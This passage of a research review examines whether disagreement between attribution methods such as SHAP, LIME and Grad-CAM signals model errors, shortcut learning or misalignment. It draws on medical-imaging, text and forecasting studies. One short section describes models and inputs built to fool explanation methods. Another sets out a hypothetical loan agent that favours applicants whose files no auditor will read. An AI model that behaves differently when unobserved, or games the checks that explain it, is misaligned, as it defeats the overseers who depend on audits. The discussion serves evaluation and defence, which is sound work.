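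The interface averages attributions over applicants with similar feature values, so it can't flag an individual applicant. Users also judge agreement by eye. All three experts who tried the interface agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction. None of this shows whether the conflicts occur where the model is wrong. The researchers could have run a small test of this with the German Credit model, which misclassified about 73 of its 300 test applicants.

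### Malaria parasites and three heatmaps

Bitew and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained six networks to vote on which species of malaria parasite, if any, appears in a small crop from a blood smear. They then explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP and kept the top quarter of pixels in each heatmap. A method "supports" a prediction if the overlap between these pixels and a box that annotators had drawn around the parasite is at least half of the area the two cover together.

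| Methods that support the prediction | Crops | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Three | 712 | 89.5% |

This measures agreement with the box, although the researchers describe it as agreement among methods. If all three methods highlighted the same stain at the edge of a crop, they would agree perfectly with each other, but the prediction would have no support. A clinic would also have no annotated box for a new smear, though it might use one drawn by a detection model.

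Bitew and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps matched each other. The average overlap was 0.58 of the combined area, which means two maps shared about 73% of their highlighted pixels. Two random maps of this size would score about 0.14. But they didn't compare the overlap between correct and incorrect predictions, which would have directly tested whether disagreement signals errors.

The support count did add something to confidence. On 683 crops from images that the researchers had kept out of training, it raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions from 0.812 to 0.836, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.008 to 0.041. There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

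- The accuracies in the table come from all 2,847 crops, including 1,708 that the networks had trained on.
- For each species, the accuracy gap between supported and unsupported predictions and its confidence interval are identical for all the crops and for the held-out ones. This is very unlikely with two different samples and suggests a reporting error.
- A heatmap that always covers a quarter of the crop can reach the required overlap only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of it. If parasites of that size are also easier to classify, support would rise with accuracy even if the heatmaps revealed nothing about the model.
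- The crops include 412 with no parasite, and it is unclear what support means for these.

The results also don't show that three methods are better than one. When LIME and SHAP supported a prediction but Grad-CAM didn't, accuracy was 78.8%, slightly below the average for predictions with one supporting method. Grad-CAM's overlap with the box might therefore provide much of the signal alone. This can't be checked because the study doesn't record which method supported a prediction when only one did.

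### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

A larger study tested one attribution at a time against confidence and found almost no benefit. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and applied them at the Institutes, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network reported up to twelve findings per X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs, and 47% to 66% of its reported findings were wrong.

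They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, adjusting for the share of the image the chest takes up. They measured confidence as the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold. The table gives results for the findings reported by one of the networks, DenseNet-121. The first two rows are AUROC values for separating correct findings from wrong ones.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
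|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heatmap concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in AUROC from adding concentration | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the last row, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a detector on separate patients from the training hospital. The detector combined the network's confidence with how much its output changed when they mirrored the image. They compared the detector's performance with and without heatmap concentration as a third input. For both networks and at every site, the confidence intervals excluded a gain above 0.011 from adding heatmap concentration.

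Adding the heatmap made the DenseNet detector worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was associated with fewer errors. Refitting the detector on local cases corrected this, but the heatmap still gave no clear improvement.

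Much of the apparent signal in Hanoi came from pooling different findings. Heatmap concentration and error rates both vary by finding, so pooling creates a link between them. Within a single finding at a single site, concentration predicted DenseNet's errors better than chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons, while confidence did so in 14 of 20. A disagreement score could mislead in the same way if methods disagree more on some findings than on others.

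These results don't settle whether disagreement between methods would help. Chapagai and colleagues note that the disagreement was large and that it might behave differently from concentration. They computed Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP attributions for up to 500 X-rays per site and know which reported findings were correct, so they could test this directly, mostly by analyzing data they already have.

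*X-MAP* (2026) takes a similar single-method approach to spam and phishing. It groups SHAP explanations into topics, builds a topic profile for reliably classified messages, and treats a large deviation from that profile as a sign of misclassification.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may also need to recognize inputs unlike its training data, such as a loan applicant from a country with a different credit system. Studies of attributions on such inputs again tend to use one method. *GAIA* (2023) looks for abnormal gradient-based attributions. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses the size of an explanation, meaning the number of pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee the same prediction when the others change slightly. For networks trained on handwritten digits, explanation size was better than confidence at identifying traffic signs and small photographs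 as unfamiliar. But these images look so different from digits that they are much easier to spot than an unusual loan applicant.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some methods to agree more on very unusual inputs. Suppose a model computes

$$f = \max(x_1 - 1,\ 0) + x_2$$

and the reference input is all zeros. Gradient × input and integrated gradients give the following scores.

| Input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
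|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| (20, 20) | 20, 20 | 19, 20 |

The two scores for $x_1$ differ by a factor of two at (2, 2) and by 5% at (20, 20). If the training data only included values up to 3, the methods would agree better on the unfamiliar input than on the ordinary one.

The same happens in any network of ReLU units. As an input moves in a straight line away from the reference input, it crosses a limited number of boundaries between the network's linear regions, and after the last one the gradient stays constant. From then on, the difference between the two attributions stays fixed, while the attributions usually keep growing. This applies to extreme values, and methods might still disagree on an unusual combination of ordinary ones. But it means that a low disagreement score doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data.

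### How to test disagreement fairly

A fair test would begin with Sarpong and Commey's check for mismatched settings and approximation error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows how much random error can matter. It sorted the values of a model's numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, this changed LIME's attributions no more than rerunning LIME on the same model did.

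The researcher should also choose the disagreement score on one set of cases and test it on another, since trying several scores and reporting the best one would exaggerate its value. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) follows this rule for a different kind of disagreement, between the answers of a small language model and those of a copy that stores its weights less precisely. The model's own uncertainty detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682, and adding disagreement between the two versions improved detection only slightly.

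In that study, disagreement tended to rise with the model's uncertainty when the second copy stored each weight in 6 bits (a rank correlation of 0.41), but tended to fall as uncertainty rose when it used 3 bits (−0.41). Disagreement between attribution methods could be just as sensitive to the choice of reference input or the number of features compared.

The most important check is whether disagreement still predicts errors among cases with the same confidence. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 high-confidence predictions, 5% of them wrong, and 1,000 low-confidence ones, 30% of them wrong. Attribution methods disagree on 20% of the high-confidence predictions and 60% of the low-confidence ones, whether or not the prediction is right.

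| | Predictions with a conflict | Wrong | Predictions without a conflict | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Unsure | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 800 | 190 (24%) | 1,200 | 160 (13%) |

Overall, predictions with a conflict are nearly twice as likely to be wrong. But within each row, the error rate is the same with and without a conflict, so a bank that already knows the model's confidence learns nothing more from the conflict. A study that reported only the bottom row would make disagreement seem useful for flagging errors.

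With continuous scores, the same check can use a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1 - P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 v + \beta_3 d$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $v$ is the variance of the predictions across an ensemble, and $d$ is the disagreement score. The researcher fits the formula with and without $d$ on one set of cases and compares the AUROC of the two versions on another. Repeating the comparison within narrow bands of confidence is also useful. If the link between confidence and errors is curved, $d$ may seem to help only because the formula treats that link as a straight line.

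The test should also include a score from only one of the methods, such as the gap between its two highest attributions. If that score works as well as disagreement, the second method is unnecessary. Disagreement should also perform at least as well as an ensemble that uses the same amount of compute.

It takes a sample with many model errors to detect a small gain. Of DenseNet's 480 findings at Stanford, 226 were wrong, and the 95% interval for the effect of adding the heatmap was about 0.025 wide. A bank whose model is wrong on 10% of applicants would need about 2,260 applicants with known outcomes to collect 226 errors.

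### Why controls matter

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of comparison can change a result, although neither is about attribution methods. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of how far asset prices would move over about three months. Each was the average of seven forecasts from versions of Google's Gemini, prompted to follow different investment approaches. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts into four groups by how much the seven disagreed, and compared their errors with those of a forecast of no price change. The errors below are in percentage points.

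| Disagreement among the seven | Average error of the AI forecasts | Average error of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The AI forecasts' error doubled from the group with the least disagreement to the group with the most, but the error of the no-change forecast, which uses no AI, rose just as much. The advisors disagreed more about assets with volatile prices, which are harder for anyone to forecast. Past volatility was also a better warning of error than disagreement. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest volatility had an average error of 8.0 points, against 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement, though this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four forecasting rounds.

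The comparison is limited because the AI forecasts usually predicted small changes, with a median of about 3 points, so their errors could never be far from those of the no-change forecast. Still, it suggests a useful control for attribution methods. If a simple logistic regression also makes more errors on the loan applicants for whom SHAP and LIME conflict, those applicants are probably just hard to predict. A bank might still want to review them, but it should check whether a score that is easier to compute would find the same people.

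Gao (2026) reports a much stronger signal in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* The task is to predict how altering two genes at once changes a cell's gene activity, when the training data include each gene altered alone but not the pair. Gao's warning score is the difference between a model's prediction and an additive one, which sums the measured effects of the two genes. The table shows how well several scores identified the worst tenth of predictions from GEARS, a neural network built for this task.

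| Warning score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with the additive prediction | 0.996 |
| Size of the predicted change | 0.983 |
| Variance of the prediction across genes | 0.983 |
| Variance across three retrained models | 0.782 |
| Distance from similar training cases | 0.599 |

Disagreement does far better than the alternatives in the last two rows, but only slightly better than the size of the predicted change, which doesn't require a second prediction. There were only 75 test predictions, so the worst tenth is seven or eight cases, too few to separate 0.996 from 0.983 reliably. Disagreement had a clearer advantage in a second dataset, where it tracked errors for every model tested, while the size of the predicted change was almost useless for some.

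Disagreement works so well for GEARS because the additive prediction is more accurate. If $f$ is the model's prediction, $a$ the additive one and $y$ the measured result, then

$$f - y = (f - a) - (y - a)$$

so the model's error is its departure from the additive prediction minus the true departure. On average, GEARS departed from the additive prediction by 0.034 and the measurements by only 0.014, so much of what GEARS added had to be wrong. The additive prediction had a lower error in all 75 tests. A laboratory would therefore do better to replace GEARS with it than to use it as an alarm.

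Disagreement was a weaker signal of error for a better model. A ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) beat the additive prediction in 60 of the 75 tests. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.53 for this model, compared with 0.98 for GEARS. When Gao defined errors using only the 20 genes that changed most in each experiment, the AUROC of disagreement for GEARS also fell, from 0.990 to 0.619.

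Attribution methods have no equivalent of the additive prediction. SHAP and LIME both describe one model's output, and neither estimates the correct output, so the difference between them can't contain the model's error the way $f - a$ does.

Even separate models can make the same errors, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies language models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. Disagreement between models identified bad estimates with an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as the spread of answers sampled within the models (0.88). But 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the models. Attribution methods applied to a single model share all of its prediction error.

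## Whether disagreement reveals a model that relies on the wrong reasons

The tests described so far look for wrong predictions. A model that relies on a shortcut may make few of them during testing, because test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The model can also be confident in its predictions. Disagreement between methods could therefore be a good sign of misalignment even if it is a poor sign of uncertainty.

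### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai ones, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained to recognize the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of images from each.

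The pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images pooled from both hospitals. Within a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, it was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

Heatmaps have helped to find such shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and of people without COVID-19 from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps of the networks' predictions often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions more than swapping random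 patches of the same size did, which confirmed that the networks used the markers.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so a network could keep relying on positioning there.

### Shortcuts that methods agree or disagree about

Suppose a network computes the log-odds of pneumonia as $4m + c$, where $m$ is 1 if the X-ray has the hospital's mark and $c$ is 1 if a lung looks cloudy. For an image with both, and an all-zeros reference input, SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input and leave-one-out all attribute 4 to the mark and 1 to the cloudy lung. The methods agree even though the network relies mainly on the mark, so a check based on disagreement would miss this fault. The same check would flag the earlier loan model, which didn't have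 the fault.

A second shortcut can make the methods conflict. Suppose the hospital's images also have a black border, $b$, and either clue is enough:

$$f = 4\min(m + b,\ 1) + c$$

For an image with all three features, the scores are as follows.

| Feature | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's mark | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black border | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
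| Cloudy lung | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shortcuts supply 4 of the 5 points, but leave-one-out and the gradient both give all the credit to the lung. Removing the mark doesn't change the score while the border remains, and saturation makes the gradient for the shortcuts zero. A radiologist who saw only the leave-one-out result would think the network was working as intended, but comparing it with SHAP would reveal that the network relies on the shortcuts.

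Now suppose that $m$ and $b$ are two genuine signs of pneumonia that usually occur together. The formula and the scores stay the same, so the methods still disagree, but the network is no longer misaligned. Disagreement depends only on the model, the input and the methods' settings, not on which features the makers intended the model to use. It can indicate misalignment only if methods tend to disagree more about shortcuts than about legitimate features.

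Methods can also agree because they all miss a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognize sheep by a colored patch in the training images and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of one of these misclassified images can't highlight the missing patch. SHAP and integrated gradients could give the patch's absence a score, but only if the reference input contains the patch.

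### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can test how methods handle shortcuts by planting one, so that they know what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* because methods disagreed in cases such as the word "eastwood" in a film review. For the same BERT model, one version of the gradient method ranked it as the most important word, gradient × input and LIME ranked it last, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion.

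They added new tokens to copies of real texts and labeled each copy according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token decided the label. In another, the order of two tokens decided it. Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. On ordinary texts, the average accuracy of the shortcut models was at most 0.6 percentage points lower, so a standard test would not have exposed them.

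The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top in short movie reviews. The gradient score here is the length of each word's gradient vector, and integrated gradients uses an all-zeros reference.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
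| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When the shortcut was a single token, the gradient and gradient × input must have ranked different words first in at least 70% of the reviews for BERT. For the LSTM, all four methods nearly always ranked the shortcut first. Both models had learned the same shortcut and relied on it almost completely, so a difference in misalignment can't explain why the methods disagreed more about BERT. Neely and colleagues had already found that methods disagree more about a transformer than about an LSTM on ordinary reviews.

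Replacing the all-zeros reference with BERT's mask token raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71, but using ten times as many steps made almost no difference. The results come from one training run per model, and real shortcuts usually involve words that also have a legitimate use. To show that disagreement reveals shortcuts, a study would also have to measure disagreement in models without shortcuts.

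### Marks that a model ignores

An attribution method may highlight a suspicious mark even when the model doesn't rely on it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and a network trained to estimate bone age learned to use the tag. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also trained networks that didn't rely on the tag.

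They scored each heatmap of a tagged image against an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated images. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
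| Bone age, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores were about the same whether or not the network used the tag, and all four methods would have raised the same false alarm. Guided backpropagation matched the ideal best, but Sarpong and Commey list it as failing a basic check because its heatmaps don't change enough when random values replace the network's weights. It may find tags well mainly because they stand out in the image.

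A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blurred background, and none of the methods reliably revealed it. They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, even if they knew there might be a shortcut, and 4 among people who saw only predictions. The heatmaps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Each person saw at most one type of explanation, so the study doesn't show whether seeing a conflict between methods would have helped.

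Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated how visible a mark is from how useful it is to the model. They trained some networks on photographs in which 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark, and others on photographs in which half of each did. The first group of networks relied partly on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

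They then tested five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. In both groups of networks, all five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. Whether an image had the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the area's importance, but whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network also highlighted the watermark.

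In a further experiment, they changed how the images encoded brightness, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. The pictures were otherwise the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the area less importance when it had a watermark, while deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more. This happened in both groups of networks. The change in encoding made methods that had previously agreed about the watermark disagree, whether or not the network relied on it.

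### Traces that people miss

Attributions may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see that evidence. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. In one of the paper's tests, heatmaps of pure noise had a similarity score of 0.965 when compared with the ideal. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the network it came from had learned a shortcut.

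For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without, on images of simple shapes, and tested the classifier on 60 held-out networks. Its accuracy was 80% for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For images that belonged to the class linked to the shortcut but didn't contain it, accuracy was 84% to 90%. So a heatmap can contain traces of a shortcut that is absent from the image, even though it can't highlight the shortcut.

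This design is hard to use in practice because a hospital would not have a hundred networks known to rely on a shortcut it hasn't discovered yet. But it could test whether disagreement helps identify faulty networks. Researchers could give one classifier the separate heatmaps from two methods, give another the differences between those heatmaps, and compare how well each recognizes the faulty networks.

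*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts by comparing how different models rank the regions of an image, so it measures disagreement between models rather than methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores human-understandable concepts instead of single features. It trained models on data with a planted shortcut in 0% to 100% of the images, then tested whether each method's scores tracked the models' growing reliance on the shortcut. On both datasets tested, the paper's own method tracked this reliance, while TCAV, an established method, showed no significant relationship to it. Such methods could therefore diverge as reliance on a shortcut grows, but the experiment did not compare their scores with each other.

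### Predicting performance on new data

A model that relies on a shortcut should do worse on data where the shortcut fails. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attributions can predict, from only ten labeled examples of such data, which of two models will do better on it.

One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" does not imply "The manager knew the athlete", but a model that only checks for shared words would predict that it does. For each model, the researchers added up the attribution on words like these and predicted that the model with the higher total would do worse. They created most of the models by giving copies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, different amounts of training on the new kind of data.

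The table shows how often several scores ranked a pair of these models correctly, using SHAP for the attributions. Random guessing gives about 50%. The first column covers recognizing paraphrases when two words have swapped places, and the others cover two ways that shared words can mislead.

| Score used to rank the models | Swapped words | Shared sequence | Shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
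| Attribution score aimed at the shortcut | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| General attribution score | 65.9% | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| Model's confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |

For swapped words, the more confident model was nearly always the worse one, so confidence can be very misleading about this kind of fault. Attributions did well only when the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, and even then they were only slightly better than checking ten answers. The general score in the table is the difference between the highest attributions in the two sentences, so computing it doesn't require knowing the shortcut.

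Attribution scores were less reliable for comparing different types of language model. Some led to the same choice of model on every sample of ten examples, but that choice was often wrong. An attribution score can therefore reflect a design difference that has little to do with how well a model handles new data. Singhal and colleagues computed SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, but did not test disagreement among them as a score.

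The language models in these shortcut experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters. The results may not carry over to today's large language models, since Zhang and colleagues found that the top word in an attribution was much more stable for larger models than for BERT.

### Comparing attributions with human expectations

Explanation alignment compares attributions with human judgments of what a model should use, information that disagreement between methods does not provide. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) measures how often, across a dataset, the pixel with the highest attribution score lies in a region that people consider relevant.

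In one test, researchers added a colored square to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the color always matched the digit and another on images where the color was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on images where the color matched, but the first was right only 46% of the time when it didn't. The pixel ranked highest by the gradient was on the digit in 5% of images for the first network and 70% for the second. This comparison exposed the shortcut without anyone having to guess that it was the square.

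A test on photographs of faces was less clear. Bang and colleagues trained two networks to detect smiles, one on data in which hair color predicted smiling and one on balanced data. The pixel ranked most important was never on the mouth for the biased network, but it was there in only 26% of images for the unbiased one. A cut-off of 50% would have flagged both networks. The researchers note that cheeks and eyes can also reveal a smile, so the result depends on which regions people mark as relevant.

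The overlap between the highlighted area and the marked object also depends on the attribution method. Across ImageNet classifiers, the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. A classifier's explanation alignment did not correlate with how well it adapted to a new set of photographs. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can match human annotations perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model relies on something outside the marked region.

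### Models built to mislead

Developers can build models that discriminate but look fair under SHAP and LIME, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes. Disagreement with other methods could expose the deception, but that seems to depend on what the developer can change.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, studied photographs altered to give a misleading heatmap under one method. Alterations aimed at guided backpropagation had much less effect on LRP, so comparing the two could have revealed the deception. But they also cite earlier work in which an attacker changed the network itself and produced misleading heatmaps under every method considered. This case is more relevant to a company that wants to hide its model's reasons, because the company controls the model.

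Rieger and Hansen's defense averages the methods' heatmaps instead of looking for conflicts between them. They show that the average error of the individual heatmaps equals the error of the averaged heatmap plus the spread of the individual heatmaps around it. They call this spread epistemic uncertainty, but it describes uncertainty about the explanation, not the model's prediction. The spread would be zero if a deception gave every method the same misleading heatmap.

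### Unintended goals

None of these studies tests whether conflicting attributions can reveal misalignment in the wider sense, where a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bang and colleagues come closest, since they present their measure as a contribution to AI alignment. But it only shows whether image classifiers use the expected part of a picture. Bastings and colleagues caution that attribution scores don't reveal a model's logic or how its input features interact.

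Attributions could still give a clue to a model's goal. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to recommend loans, and each file states whether an auditor will read it. The agent's tendency to approve a loan is $q + 3u$, where $q$ is the applicant's credit quality and $u$ is 1 if no auditor will read the file and 0 otherwise. For an unaudited applicant with $q = 1$ and an all-zeros reference, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input all attribute 3 to the missing audit and 1 to credit quality. This should worry the bank even though the methods agree. If the bank explained only audited files, it would see nothing unusual, because $u$ would be 0 and receive an attribution of 0.

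Even the attribution for the unaudited file doesn't establish the agent's goal. Its goal may be to approve as many loans as it can without getting caught. Or staff may have sent the most doubtful applications to auditors, making unaudited applicants better risks in the training data. The same formula fits both explanations, so each method would return the same scores in either case. To tell them apart, the bank would need to study the agent's behavior in new situations. For example, it could tell the agent that auditors now choose files at random and see whether the agent still favors unaudited ones.

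## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Agreement between attribution methods is at most evidence about what a model used, and the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the methods are. A developer who sees conflict as a warning may take agreement as reassurance, but in the audit example the bank still had reason to worry after three methods agreed.

### Robustness reasoning

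Scientists often trust a result more when several methods produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls such a result robust and argues that it is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. If each of $m$ independent methods errs with probability $p$, they all err with probability $p^m$, so three such methods that each err 30% of the time would all err 2.7% of the time.

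Wimsatt also gives an example in which this reasoning failed. Group selection is the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that each weakened group selection, and every model made at least three of them. The models differed in most of their other assumptions, which had made their agreement look like independent support.

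### Criteria for robust explanations

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply robustness reasoning to explanations of neural networks. They propose one criterion for comparing methods and another for assessing a single method. Let a case $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $X(z)$ and $\hat X(z)$ be two methods' explanations of it. The function $\phi$ converts the second explanation to the format of the first, $d$ measures the distance between explanations, and $d'$ measures the distance between cases.

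| | Two methods | One method |
|---|---|---|
| Same or similar cases | $d(X(z), \phi(\hat X(z))) < \varepsilon$ | If $d'(z_1, z_2)$ is small, $d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) < \delta$ |
| Very different cases | If $d'(z_1, z_2)$ is large, $d(X(z_1), \phi(\hat X(z_2))) > \varepsilon$ | If $d'(z_1, z_2)$ is large, $d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) > \delta$ |

The thresholds depend on the context and can differ from cell to cell. The second row excludes methods that agree because they return nearly the same explanation for everything. Since different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version in which the second row only has to hold with high probability.

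Before comparing attribution methods, researchers should check each one on its own. The methods must also explain the same thing, so a LIME explanation of one prediction can't confirm a SHAP summary of the whole model. They should also be prone to different kinds of error, since otherwise they could agree because they share the same flaw.

A correct attribution can fail these criteria. In the saturated model $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5x_2$, moving $x_1$ from 0.99 to 1.01 hardly changes the output, but the gradient for $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is correct at both points but fails the test for similar cases.

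Schuster and Boge's paper is purely conceptual. They cite studies in which an explanation's failure to meet a criterion gave a reason for distrust, as when heatmaps looked much the same for a trained network and a random one. They leave open how often explanations that pass are correct. Researchers could test this on models where they already know what determines the output.

### How much three agreeing methods show

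Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model relied most on feature A for a particular applicant. Before running any attribution method, the bank puts the probability at 0.5. Each method names A as the top feature with probability 0.8 if the model did rely on it most, and with probability 0.3 if it did not. If three independent methods all name A, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = 0.95$$

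If the three methods share all their errors, the second and third only repeat the first, and the probability is $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73$. Real methods probably fall in between. In the middle rows below, the methods share all their errors on some inputs and err independently on the rest, and the bank can't tell the two kinds of input apart.

| Inputs on which the methods act as one | All name A if the model relied on it most | All name A if it did not | Probability after agreement |
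|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.027 | 95% |
| One in five | 0.570 | 0.082 | 87% |
| Half | 0.656 | 0.164 | 80% |
| All | 0.800 | 0.300 | 73% |

Even a little dependence weakens the evidence from agreement. If the three methods behave as a single method on a fifth of inputs, agreement among all three is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent methods, which would give 88%.

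The first row also shows that independent methods often conflict. Even when A is the right answer, all three name it only 51% of the time. If two name A and the third doesn't, the probability that A is right is 67%, lower than if the bank had run only one method and it had named A. Methods that never conflict may share all their errors, so some past disagreement makes their agreement more convincing.

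Two methods can work differently and still not be independent in the sense the calculation needs. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that the gains multiply if the methods' results are independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. Without that independence, two pieces of evidence can support a hypothesis less than either does alone. Suppose that when the model relies on A, two methods miss it on different inputs, so both name it 60% of the time. When the model doesn't rely on A, both methods wrongly name it on the same inputs, which happens 30% of the time. If both methods name A, the probability that the model relies on it is $0.6/0.9 = 67\%$, lower than the 73% when only one method is used.

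A conspicuous feature could cause errors of this kind. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, five methods highlighted a watermark about equally whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. If methods highlight A equally often in both situations, their agreement leaves the probability at 50%, however many agree.

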